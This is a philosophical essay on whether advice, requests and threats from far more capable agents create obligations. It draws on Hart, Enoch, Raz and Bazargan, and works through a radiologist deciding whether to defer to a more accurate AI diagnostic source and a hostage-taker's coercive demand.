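# Whether the advice and threats of far more capable agents create obligations

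## How another agent's words can change what one ought to do

People can change what others ought to do by speaking to them. A colleague's request, an officer's order or a stranger's warning can give the hearer a new reason to act, or reveal one the hearer had not noticed. Moral philosophers and philosophers of law study how this works. It is harder to settle when the speaker is far more intelligent or powerful than the hearer. If such an agent advises, asks or threatens us, are we obliged to comply? If we ignore it, are we acting wrongly, imprudently or neither?

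In 416 BC Athens landed more than three thousand soldiers on Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta, and sent envoys to demand that it become a tribute-paying ally. In the dialogue Thucydides composed, the envoys decline to argue that Athens has any right to rule. They warn that resistance will mean destruction, and present this partly as advice, saying that a well-advised people would submit and be better off for it. The Melians ask to stay neutral and friendly. Athens refused, the Melians fought, and after a siege the Athenians killed the grown men and sold the women and children into slavery. Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), cite the Athenian ultimatum to submit or suffer as a conditional threat. The Melians had counted on Spartan help, and their refusal was a bad bet on survival. It is much less clear that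 they did anything wrong, or whether they would have wronged the Athenians who demanded their submission or the children who shared the consequences.

### Reasons and obligations

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a belief, and other considerations may outweigh it. Rain is a reason to stay in, but a friend's birthday may be a better reason to go out. An obligation is stricter because it is an act one must do, and failing to do it without excuse is a fault that others can blame one for.

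In *Because I Said So*, the legal philosopher William Edmundson says that it is harder to give someone a duty than a reason. Most reasons are weak, and nobody expects us to respond to every one. But people do expect us to do what duty requires, and if we fail we do wrong and face anything from resentment to physical punishment. So showing that someone has a reason to do as a powerful agent says is not enough to show that they have a duty to do it.

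Reasons can also be prudential or moral. Prudential reasons rest on the agent's own interests, so a Melian who wanted to live had a strong prudential reason to surrender. A person who ignores a prudential reason may be foolish without wronging anyone. Moral reasons hold whether or not acting on them serves the agent's interests. The island's leaders had a moral reason to protect its children, and would have had it even if they had not cared about the children at all.

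### Advice, request, command and threat

Grammar is a poor guide to what a speaker is doing. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that people use the imperative mood to ask for the salt, to warn someone of a snake in the grass and to rob a bank clerk. These uses differ in how the speaker means to affect the hearer's reasons.

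An adviser tries to help the hearer act on reasons that already apply. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, illustrates this with a parent talking to a teenager who is leaving for a party. "Be home by 10:30!" is an order, since the house rules cover curfews, and the teenager can challenge it only by getting the parent to change her mind. The house rules do not cover drinking, so "Don't drink more than two beers!" is advice. The teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third, and a parent who loses that argument has to take the advice back, whereas she may impose the curfew even when everyone knows it is not for the best. Habgood-Coote allows an exception for people stuck between equally good options, where the point of the advice may be to break the tie. Otherwise the person advised still has the problem and the responsibility for deciding. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with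 Words*, takes a similar view of moral advice: the adviser invites someone to deliberate about reasons and does not demand compliance.

A hearer can heed advice, giving it weight in their own deliberation, or defer to it, adopting the adviser's verdict in place of their own. Habgood-Coote points out that plenty of good advice does not call for deference, because people often consult friends who know no more than they do. The pull towards deference comes from a gap in knowledge, which may be enormous when the adviser is far more capable.

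In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes command from counsel. Someone who commands gives no reason beyond his own will, while a counsellor argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes thinks a man may be obliged to do what another commands, for instance because he has covenanted to obey, but cannot be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". That reason holds only when the hurt is his alone. A captain who ignores a pilot's advice about a reef endangers the passengers too.

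Someone who makes a request tries to give the hearer a new reason to act while leaving them free to say no. Lewis (2018), in *The discretionary normativity of requests*, imagines that Sioned is running for election and badly wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion knows this, and Sioned knows that she knows, but the job would be a great burden to Ffion and she has not offered. Then Sioned asks her. Sioned has told Ffion nothing new, so she cannot merely have pointed out a reason that Ffion had missed. Yet the request strengthens the case for accepting, perhaps enough to outweigh the burden, and Ffion may still decline without failing in any duty.

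A speaker who gives a command tries to create an obligation. This requires practical authority, the standing to create obligations for others by telling them what to do. A command phrased politely is still a command rather than a request. In another of Lewis's examples, a mechanic says to her apprentice "please would you change the oils", and an apprentice who treats the job as optional has misunderstood her badly. A command also need not be backed by a penalty. Hart took a command to be an appeal to respect for authority, whereas the bank robber appeals only to fear.

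The remaining case is the threat, a declared intention to harm someone, or someone they care about, unless they comply with a demand. Reichberg and Syse distinguish threats from warnings with an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her. If he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her, because he is committing himself to causing the harm rather than reporting a danger. Someone who makes a threat still leaves the victim a choice, unlike someone who handcuffs her and carries her off. He arranges things so that she chooses the lesser of two evils. He need not claim any right to her obedience, and the Athenian envoys claimed none.

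### Hart's gunman

Hart uses his best-known example, in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, to examine how a threat affects its victim's obligations. A gunman demands B's money and threatens to shoot unless he gets it. If B hands over the money, we would say that he was obliged to, but not that he had an obligation or a duty to do so.

On Hart's account, "B was obliged to pay" is mainly a statement about B's psychology. It means that he believed something bad would happen if he refused, and paid to avoid it. We talk this way only when the harm is serious compared with what B would lose by complying (a threat to pinch him would not do), and probably only when B has reasonable grounds for thinking that the gunman might carry out the threat. "B had an obligation" is a different kind of statement, because its truth does not depend on fear. A man has an obligation to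 report for military service even if he has bribed the police and the court and runs no risk of punishment. A hardened swindler who slips away without paying the rent had an obligation to pay it, though he felt no pressure to. Hart used such cases against the theory, which he attributed to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin among others, that to have an obligation just is to be likely to suffer for disobedience. If that were right, it would be a contradiction to say that the man who bribed the court still had a duty to serve, and it plainly is not.

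Hart explains obligation by appeal to social rules. A group thinks a rule imposes obligations when its members put serious pressure on those who break it, believe the rule is necessary to social life or to some valued part of social life, and recognise that following it may conflict with what a person wants. One can doubt this explanation, since groups put serious pressure behind some very bad rules, and still accept Hart's distinction between being obliged to do something, as the gunman's victim is, and having an obligation to do it.

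The contrast shows only that a threat of harm is not enough to create an obligation. Someone under threat might still have an obligation to comply for some other reason, and settling this requires a closer account of how one person gives another a reason.

### Three ways of giving a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes three things that "giving someone a reason" can mean. He had already worked out this account in more detail in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011).

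One way is to point out a reason that already exists. Suppose I am about to tell a colleague exactly what I think of him, and you remind me how the scene would affect the atmosphere in the department. You have given me a reason to keep quiet, but only in the sense that you have drawn my attention to it. Enoch calls this purely epistemic reason-giving.

Another way is to change the facts so that an existing reason applies in a new way. When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a reason to buy less of it. The increase triggers the general reason they already had to save money, whether or not she intended it to. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps onto the road gives a driver a reason to stop, because the driver already had a reason to stop if anybody crossed.

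The last way is to create a reason just by asking or commanding, which Enoch calls robust reason-giving. Suppose I have written a mediocre paper on a topic that does not interest you. You have no reason to read it until I ask you to take a look. According to Enoch, I have tried to give you a reason robustly if I intend to give you one, make that intention plain, and intend your reason to depend on your recognising it. I succeed only if there is already some general reason for you to do as I ask, within limits and in the right sort of relationship. Enoch therefore considers robust reason-giving a special case of triggering. A command creates an obligation only if something in the moral background gives that speaker's commands their force, which the intention to impose a duty cannot do.

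Like the grocer, someone who makes a threat triggers a reason the hearer already has. Enoch compares "If you don't do it, I will kill you" with "If you don't do it, Bad Guy will kill you". Other things equal, the hearer has the same reason to comply in both cases, which is to stay alive, and the first speaker's wish to give a reason adds nothing to it. Enoch distinguishes requests from threats by what the speaker needs from the hearer, which answers the objection that the two differ little if requests also work by triggering. If I ask you to read my paper and you do so only to stay on good terms with the head of department, who overheard me, my request has not worked as I intended. But a gunman whose victim complies gets everything he wanted, even if the victim treats him as a mere hazard, like a falling rock.

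Enoch also discusses a case from David Estlund that fills the gap left by Hart's gunman. The young son of a brutal dictator "orders" you to do something. He has no authority to order anybody about, even under his father's rules, but if you disobey, his father will fly into a rage and brutalise innocent people. Enoch thinks you have a reason, and indeed an obligation, to do what the boy says, though you do not owe it to him. You already had a reason to protect innocent people from disaster, and the boy has changed the facts so that obeying him is the way to do it.

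In this scheme, an agent who knows far more than we do can point out many more reasons that we have missed, and one who can do far more to the world can trigger many more of the reasons we already have. Neither ability obviously gives an agent the standing to create obligations by command.

### The argument

The argument examined here is meant to work without that standing. Its claim is that when the source is sufficiently superior, reasons the hearer already has are enough to make not listening a failure. Several well-known positions are similar. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz grounds authority in how much better people do by following it. Hobbes based God's right to rule on irresistible power. Nick Bostrom has argued both for respecting a "cosmic host" of far more powerful beings and for drawing on the moral judgment of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance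 in virtually all domains of interest.

The version about advice runs as follows.

A1. The source is far more reliable than I am on the question at hand. This is false if the source is competent on other questions but not this one, or if its interests conflict with mine and it slants its advice to suit them. Hobbes put compatible interests first among the conditions of a good counsellor because of this second risk.

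A2. If I act against its advice, I am more likely to make a mistake. This is false if I know something relevant that the source does not, so that my disagreement is a sign that the source is wrong.

A3. Knowingly raising that chance without good cause is imprudent if the error would harm me, and wrong if it would harm others. This is false if raising a risk without good cause is sometimes neither imprudent nor wrong, for instance because the increase is tiny.

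A4. I have no good cause to take the extra risk. This is false if something else is worth that risk, such as making up one's own mind about whom to marry.

So if I act against the advice, I act imprudently or wrongly.

The version about threats is shorter, but the step from cost to failure needs a premise of its own.

T1. The source can make refusal very costly. This fails if the source lacks the power that it says it has.

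T2. The source will do the harm if I refuse, and will not if I comply. This is false if the source is bluffing, or if it means to do the harm either way.

T3. Refusing to comply when refusal will lead to great harm is imprudent if the harm falls on me and immoral if it falls on others. This claim is false if complying would be worse or would itself be wrong, or if the threatener alone is to blame for harm they choose to inflict.

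So if I refuse, I fail, either in prudence or in morality.

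## The doctor who overrules a more accurate adviser

The argument about advice looks strongest when the hearer knows that the adviser has a good record, the question has a right answer, and somebody else will suffer if the hearer gets it wrong. Such cases arise in medicine. Suppose a radiologist sees no bleeding on a patient's brain scan, but another source, such as a senior colleague or a computer program, reports a bleed. She knows that this source makes fewer mistakes than she does, but she sticks to her own reading.

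### Socrates on the one who knows

Plato's *Crito* contains an early version of the case against her. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants him to escape, partly because people will think badly of Socrates' friends if they let him die. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, Socrates gets Crito to agree that an athlete should eat, drink and exercise as one man, his physician or trainer, thinks best. If the athlete listens instead to the many who know nothing about the subject, he will ruin his body. Socrates thinks that if anyone knows about right and wrong, we should likewise follow that person's opinion, or we will damage the part of us that acting rightly improves.

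Socrates concedes that the many can put people to death. He thinks this power gives him no reason to accept their opinion, because what matters is living well and not merely living.

Hobbes would deny that an athlete has any obligation to listen to his trainer, because an athlete who ignores his trainer harms only himself. The radiologist's mistake would harm her patient. She can also check a diagnostic source's past reports against what surgeons and later scans found. Socrates, who lacked this advantage, says "if there is anyone who knows", names nobody, and proposes that he and Crito work the matter out together.

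In his introduction to *Crito* (Project Gutenberg), Benjamin Jowett describes Socrates as having always followed only reason and the opinion of the one wise or skilled man. These can conflict, as they do when the radiologist's own reasoning leads her to "no bleed" and the more skilled source reports one.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz thought the conflict was only apparent, because a person can judge for herself that she should follow someone else. He called his account of authority the service conception, since on his view an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out the account's conditions.

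According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. In the radiologist's case, those reasons concern the patient's brain. If a hospital had tuned a program to report fewer bleeds to save money on follow-up scans, the program would fail this condition, however sophisticated it was.

According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepted his directives and tried to follow them than if she acted on those reasons directly. This depends on both parties, so the same source can have authority over a novice but not over an expert.

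Raz's pre-emption thesis is that an authority's directive replaces some of the hearer's other reasons. He illustrates it with two people who cannot agree about a debt and ask an arbitrator to settle it. If each then acts on his own view of the debt anyway, they might as well not have asked. The arbitrator has already taken their reasons into account, so weighing those reasons again alongside his ruling would count them twice. In Raz's terms, the ruling gives each of them a reason to comply and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

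Raz also allows that on some matters it is better to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Kirby calls this the independence condition and connects it with autonomy, since people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. Someone who let a very accurate matchmaker choose their spouse might have a happier marriage and still have lost something of value. The radiologist, however, is not shaping her own life when she decides whether a stranger's brain is bleeding. The patient's choice about whether to risk an operation is different, and the source's accuracy about bleeds does not settle it.

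### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund thinks greater accuracy is not enough to give a source authority. If it were, a great many experts would have authority over the rest of us. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more say over policy, Estlund called this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A person who argues "I'm right about what the law should be, therefore I should rule" has left out the premise that being right entitles someone to rule.

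Part of Estlund's case is specific to politics. He argues that some reasonable citizens could doubt that the economists know best, and that this is enough to make enforcing the economists' decisions on everybody unjustified. But he leaves open that someone can be boss. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that his question was not rhetorical and may have a satisfactory answer in some cases.

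A follower of Raz can try to supply the missing premise. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, proposes that people have reason to take permissible steps towards meeting their moral requirements, and that following someone more reliable than themselves is one such step. He sets aside the idea that experts deserve obedience as a mark of respect, since one could respect them just as well by listening carefully to them or giving them trophies.

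In his example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and the one doctor on board cannot carry out the resuscitation himself but can tell someone else how to do it. The person he instructs ought to do what he says, and ought to do it because he says so. She already had a duty to try to save the passenger's life, and she will do it better by following his orders than by guessing. If she had no reason to save the passenger, the doctor's orders would not give her one. His authority over her therefore comes from her duty to the passenger, and it covers one task for a few minutes.

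Viehoff limits this argument by adding that followers must be better at identifying the expert than at answering the question themselves. Suppose a radiologist who is right 70% of the time on her own has to choose between two programs, one right 95% of the time and the other 50%. If she cannot tell which is which and picks at random, she will be right 72.5% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points more often than on her own. Viehoff thinks people can often meet the condition in medicine, because even those who disagree about medicine in general can see that one doctor has a higher success rate than her colleagues. He is much more doubtful that they can meet it on moral questions.

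A related complaint is that Raz's account justifies too much authority. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) discusses Kenneth Einar Himma's version, that the account places no substantive limits on what an authority may do, and replies that Raz does limit an authority's jurisdiction, although "reluctantly and equivocally". For the radiologist, the limit is that the source's record on brain bleeds gives it no authority over how she runs her department.

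A diagnostic source that reports a bleed doesn't order the radiologist to do anything. It has at most epistemic authority, meaning that it is so much more reliable than she is on this question that she has reason to believe what it reports. In Enoch's terms, the report triggers a reason she already had, because she was already bound to look after the patient and the report is evidence of what that requires. Estlund's objection applies to sources that claim a right to rule, so it doesn't settle how seriously she must take the evidence.

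### What a disagreement shows

Suppose the only possible answers are bleed and no bleed, and the radiologist is right 70% of the time and the source 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so her being wrong about a patient doesn't change the chance that the source is wrong about him. The probability that the source is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. The probability that she is right and the source is wrong is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%. They therefore disagree on 32% of patients, and the source is right in 28.5/32, or 89%, of those disagreements.

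A radiologist who is right 99% of the time should react very differently to the same source. The source is right and she is wrong for 0.95% of patients, while she is right and the source is wrong for 4.95%. When they disagree, the source is right only 16% of the time.

| Out of 10,000 patients | Radiologist right 70% of the time | Radiologist right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,650 | 9,405 |
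| Only the source right | 2,850 | 95 |
| Only the radiologist right | 350 | 495 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 5 |
| Source right when they disagree | 89% | 16% |

The independence assumption doesn't affect which of them is right more often when they disagree. If the 70% radiologist and the source never made a mistake about the same patient, the source would be right in 86% of their disagreements. If she also made every mistake the source made, it would be right in all of them. With the 99% radiologist, the source would be right in between zero and 17% of disagreements, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

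It matters much more whether these averages apply to the patient in front of her. A radiologist who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time about one kind of scan, and the right-hand column then describes her position when she reads that kind. How common bleeds are also matters. Suppose only one patient in a hundred has a bleed, and the source reports one where the 70% radiologist sees nothing. The chance of a bleed is then only about 8%. The source is still right in 89% of all their disagreements, but in most of those disagreements the radiologist has reported a bleed that is not there.

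Real programs show the same pattern. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compared a program's readings of emergency scans with those of residents, who are doctors in training. The study found 12 bleeds that the residents had missed, and the program flagged six of them. It also flagged 101 scans with no bleed, often because of a thickened membrane, a dense tumour or a scan artefact. If the residents read all 101 correctly, a flag that contradicted a resident was right about one time in eighteen.

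*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several centres, found that fully trained radiologists were more accurate than AI services at detecting intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), or bleeding inside the skull. The radiologists caught 98.9% of bleeds and the AI caught 95.9%. The AI caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught all 45 that the AI missed. So when they disagreed and there was a bleed, the AI was right 21% of the time. A hospital that ignored the AI because it was less accurate would have missed those 12 bleeds. An adviser can therefore deserve consideration even if it is no more accurate than the person it advises, as long as it makes different mistakes.

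### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's pre-emption thesis to belief. She argues that people who recognise an epistemic authority should let its verdict replace their own reasons for or against a belief. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether people should treat very accurate AI systems in this way.

The main argument for always following the source is its track record. If a source reliably outperforms me, following it only some of the time will make me less accurate than always following it. In the example above, the radiologist who is right 70% of the time on her own diagnoses 95% of her patients correctly if she always follows the source, but only 82.5% if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

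But suppose that in 20 of every 320 disagreements she has evidence the source lacked, such as an old scan showing that the suspicious white patch has been there for years, and that she is right in 15 of those 20. If she overrules the source only in those cases, she will be right about 96% of her patients, which is better than either would do alone. If she instead overrules it in 20 cases where she feels sure but her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, her accuracy falls to about 93%. So the track-record argument also applies to overruling. To know whether to trust herself over the source, a radiologist needs a record of how her past disagreements with it turned out.

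Pre-emption also has an odd effect on her confidence. If the source's verdict replaces her own, she should be 95% sure of it whether or not she agreed with it beforehand. A radiologist who weighs all the evidence will be about 98% sure when they agree and 89% sure when they disagree. This difference can change whether she treats a patient. Suppose half her patients have a disease whose treatment is so dangerous that it is worth giving only when the chance of disease is above 92%. If the source finds the disease and she does not, she should withhold the treatment, but a radiologist who has discarded her own reading will give it.

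Lange has three objections to pre-emption, and thinks each is more serious for AI than for human experts. First, an authority may not have considered everything the non-expert knows, and people impressed by a system's general success may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. Second, people can become stuck with a bad authority. Bad human experts often reveal themselves through inconsistency or hesitation, but a bad AI system may show no such signs. Third, if a system returns a verdict without reasons, a doctor who gives up her own reasons has nothing left with which to understand the case.

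The worry about being stuck with a bad authority seems to me the weakest of these objections to pre-emption, because on Zagzebski's view people should defer to sources that are in fact reliable. A doctor who defers to a bad source has picked the wrong source, and she could make the same mistake while weighing all the evidence. The objection about missing evidence is stronger, because the old scan is the very evidence the radiologist would have to disregard. People who read scans can often see that a program has gone wrong. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 examinations, shows examples of false alarms that a human reader could easily dismiss. It also reports eight bleeds that both radiologists missed and at least one program caught.

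Lange proposes instead that the user treat a system's output as one reason among others. In practice, the user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in four situations: the question lies outside what people have tested the system on, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is closer to pre-emption than it sounds, because both views tell her to go along with the system when none of the four conditions holds. Defenders of pre-emption can also accept at least the conditions about testing and bias, which concern whether the source is reliable. The main disagreement is over the old scan, where Lange seems to be right.

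Lange also worries that doctors who always defer will lose the skill they need to notice a system's mistakes. Premise A4 of the argument about advice says the hearer has no good cause to take extra risk, but preserving this skill might be one. However, a radiologist can keep her skill without putting her patients at extra risk, by forming her own view of each scan before she looks at the program's.

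### Culpable ignorance

Whether the radiologist should have followed the source is a separate question from whether she is to blame for not doing so. People often excuse a mistake because the person who made it did not know better. This excuse is weaker if they should have known better.

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who treats a premature infant with a high concentration of oxygen and badly damages the infant's eyes. He means well and doesn't know that this much oxygen is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a study in a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure, which left him ignorant, a "benighting act". When he later gives the oxygen, he is doing what he believes is best. We can fairly clearly blame him for not reading the journal, but it is harder to say whether we can also blame him for the infant's blindness. Another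 doctor may have been just as lazy but never had a premature infant to treat, and one might think that the two are equally bad doctors who differ only in luck.

Doctors did restrict oxygen for premature infants to prevent blindness, but according to the Daily Herald, researchers began to discover in the 1960s that reducing it could also be dangerous. A 1973 article in the *Lancet* concluded that 16 infants had died for every case of blindness the restriction prevented. So a conscientious doctor who followed the journals may have done more harm than a colleague who never read them. We would still not blame her or praise him, because fault depends on what a careful doctor would have done with the evidence available at the time. The journals were also right that oxygen caused blindness, but doctors relied on them for the wider question of how much oxygen premature infants should have.

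Raz's account has a similar requirement. He holds that an authority must be knowable to those subject to it, and Kirby quotes his explanation that something is knowable if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal it. The radiologist is not at fault for not knowing that her hospital's program is right 95% of the time if the program has no published record. But if the figures are in a report on her desk, she is in much the same position as Smith's doctor.

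The radiologist who knows the record and overrules the source cannot plead ignorance. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, has no evidence beyond what the source has, and follows her own reading because she dislikes having a machine correct her. Knowingly exposing her patient to a greater risk of error for no good reason is a moral failure. But if she looks again, recognises the white patch as an old calcium deposit and overrules the source for that reason, she has done what she should, even if this turns out to be the rare case in which she was mistaken.

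Even the 99% radiologist can have a duty to act on the source's warning while reasonably thinking that it is probably wrong. Suppose she has seen no bleed, the source has reported one, and she now puts the chance of a bleed at 16%. She should still believe that there is none. But if the next step is a drug that would make a bleed much worse, 16% may be far too high a risk, and she may have to order another scan or ask a colleague to look. Whether she should do so depends on the case, because delay can also harm a patient who may be having a stroke.

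### What mock jurors thought

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on how ordinary people judge radiologists in this position, and published it in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in two invented malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing about AI. The others learned that the radiologist had used an AI system and whether it had found the abnormality, and some also learned how often it made errors.

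In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no mention of AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half did. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly three-quarters did. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but an accurate warning was available only in the last. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

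These results suggest that many people think ignoring a correct warning makes a mistake worse, but they do not show that people are right to think so. The participants saw only a disagreement in which the AI turned out to be correct. When a 99% accurate radiologist overrules a 95% accurate source, she is right 84% of the time, and nobody sues her over those cases. A juror who hears only about the remaining 16% could easily conclude that she is reckless. Radiologists have long faced a version of this problem without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. The article attributes this to hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that they would have seen it coming.

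A follow-up study suggests how the radiologist could have made people judge her less harshly. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The lower figure is close to the one for cases with no AI.

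In both versions, the radiologist overruled an accurate warning and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. If participants had thought she was obliged to defer to the AI, the extra reading should not have helped her much. It seems more likely that they wanted her to take the warning seriously and would forgive an honest disagreement. The study did not collect their reasons, though, and some may have thought only that two readings showed more effort than one.

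Verdicts like these also give radiologists a reason unrelated to accuracy to go along with AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with it, because if they do and are wrong, someone will use the disagreement against them. When they go along for this reason, patients go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for health care. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit and so orders a scan she thinks is useless is more like Hart's bank clerk than a doctor taking good advice. In Hart's sense, she is obliged to order the scan, whether or not she has an obligation to.

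### To whom the duty is owed

Before reading the follow-up case, participants learned that radiologists "owe a duty of care to the patients they diagnose", AJMC reports. The researchers did not ask whether the radiologist had wronged the AI, a question that would have sounded strange. It would sound only a little less strange to ask whether she had wronged a senior colleague by overruling his advice. He might resent being brushed off before he finished, but that complaint is about manners, and he could make it even if he were less accurate than she was.

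Raz's own view on this point is not entirely clear. Kirby notes that, for Raz, the duties an authority creates by command are in some sense owed to the authority. That may be true of a soldier and an officer, but it does not fit Viehoff's plane, where the person following instructions owes it to the passenger to follow them carefully. It fits even less well when the source has given no command.

One way to find out who is owed a duty is to ask who can waive it. If I promise to drive you to the airport, only you, and not your neighbour, can release me from the promise. Suppose the radiologist tells her patient about both readings and how reliable each has been, and he prefers to rely on hers. If he is competent to decide and nobody else is at risk, he can release her from having to act on the source's report. The source cannot release her, just as a colleague who said "ignore me if you like"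 would not change her duty, because the patient might still have a bleed. The patient is also the one who can hold her to account, and Stephen Darwall thinks we should understand obligation in terms of this kind of accountability.

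## The hostage-taker's demand

The radiologist had a duty to act on an accurate report because her patient was in danger, and the source had only reported that danger. A hostage-taker creates the danger to get her way. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a villain who has taken fifty innocent people hostage and credibly threatens to kill them unless you kill an innocent woman against whom she holds an irrational grudge. If you kill the woman, the villain will release the hostages unharmed. If you refuse, she will kill them and leave the woman alone.

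Hart's gunman threatened the man whose money he wanted, so the man had a prudential reason to pay. In Bazargan's HOSTAGE case, you are in no danger yourself, and the villain relies on your concern for the hostages.

### Moral coercion

Bazargan calls this moral coercion. The coercer deliberately forces someone to choose between two harms to different third parties, one of which is worse from an impartial standpoint. Choosing a harm can mean inflicting it, enabling someone else to inflict it, or letting it happen. The coercer makes it impossible to prevent both harms so that the person will choose the lesser one, and knows that this person will have, or think she has, a moral reason to do so.

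In the active form, the coercer threatens to do something worse unless the other person complies. In the passive form, she makes no demand but arranges things so that not doing what she wants is worse. Bazargan's cases also differ in who would do the harm.

| Case | What the coercer wants | What happens otherwise | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOSTAGE | You kill one innocent person | The villain kills fifty hostages | Active |
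| HOSTAGE 2 | You let her rob a bank | The robber kills a dozen hostages | Active |
| SHIELD | You let her kill one innocent person | You shoot her through three children she is holding as a shield | Passive |
| ALLEY | You throw her bomb away from thirty children, towards the one person she wants dead | The bomb kills the children | Passive |

The argument about threats has to show how the bad consequences of refusing imply a failure by the person who refuses, and moral coercion can provide that step. Bazargan points out that a man with overwhelming prudential reasons to hand over his wallet is still morally free to refuse. But if the moral reasons for complying are decisive, the coercer has left the person threatened no permissible way to refuse.

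People disagree about whether the reasons in HOSTAGE are decisive. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person will refuse however many hostages there are, and Bazargan accepts that this sort of threat has little influence on such a person. The case is much clearer if the villain will kill an innocent person unless you give her a thousand dollars, because paying wrongs nobody. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017) discusses a mugger who threatens a bystander's life to get your wallet. White thinks others could reasonably criticise you for callousness if you refused and the bystander died. If you can easily spare the money and nothing else is at stake, it is hard to deny that you ought to pay. Like the dictator's son in Enoch's discussion, the villain has no authority over you, yet you have an obligation to do as she says.

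White's explanation of what is wrong with such threats fits this result. Each of us is responsible for making sure that our own behavior is permissible. The mugger refuses to do this and leaves you to make sure that she doesn't commit murder. White compares this to theft, since you now have a responsibility that you should not have to bear, just as a thief has property that she has no right to.

### Liability for giving in

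Suppose you are obliged to kill the villain's enemy. Bazargan thinks the enemy may still be entitled to defend herself against you, and that you may owe her compensation for any harm you do. Killing her is the lesser evil, but she has done nothing to lose her right to life, so you would wrong her even though you were doing the right thing, all things considered.

Bazargan argues that you share responsibility for the bystander's death in ALLEY even though the villain is to blame. The argument compares ALLEY with a case in which a bomb left over from an old war rolls off a roof by accident. You might see exactly the same thing in both cases, a bomb falling towards thirty children. It would be strange if you were less responsible in ALLEY merely because, unknown to you, somebody had planned it. Your responsibility is lower than usual in both cases because you had so few options. The villain's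 involvement still matters, because she is more responsible than you. If the bystander can save himself by stopping her, he must do that and leave you alone, but if he cannot reach her, he may defend himself against you.

The claim about compensation is plausible. A driver who swerves through a garden to avoid a child has done the right thing but should still make sure the owner gets a new fence. It is less obvious that the driver should pay for all of it. In HOSTAGE, the fifty people you saved gained far more than you did, and if the villain has disappeared, it seems fairer for them to share the cost of compensating the dead woman's family.

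The claim about self-defence is harder to accept. For Bazargan, a person is liable to harm only if she has done something to forfeit her right against it, and it is odd to forfeit a right by doing one's duty. Bazargan replies that anyone who infringes another person's right becomes liable to whatever it takes to prevent or repair the infringement. But the woman could be permitted to shoot you even if you had forfeited nothing, because nobody has to let herself be killed for fifty strangers. So Bazargan gives good reason to think that the woman may resist, but weaker reason to think that you have forfeited any right. The difference matters because you may not shoot back to save yourself if you have forfeited your right, but perhaps you may if you have not.

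### Letting evil succeed

Many people feel that giving in to a villain is worse than making the same choice after an accident, because it lets evil succeed. Bazargan tries to explain this feeling through the villain's intentions. Many philosophers think that, other things equal, killing someone intentionally is worse than killing them as a foreseen side effect. When you throw the bomb in ALLEY, you don't intend the bystander's death, but the villain does, and you carry out her plan. Bazargan concludes that you should give his death as much weight as an intentional killing. You also have some freedom to refuse to let her use you, even if complying would be slightly better overall.

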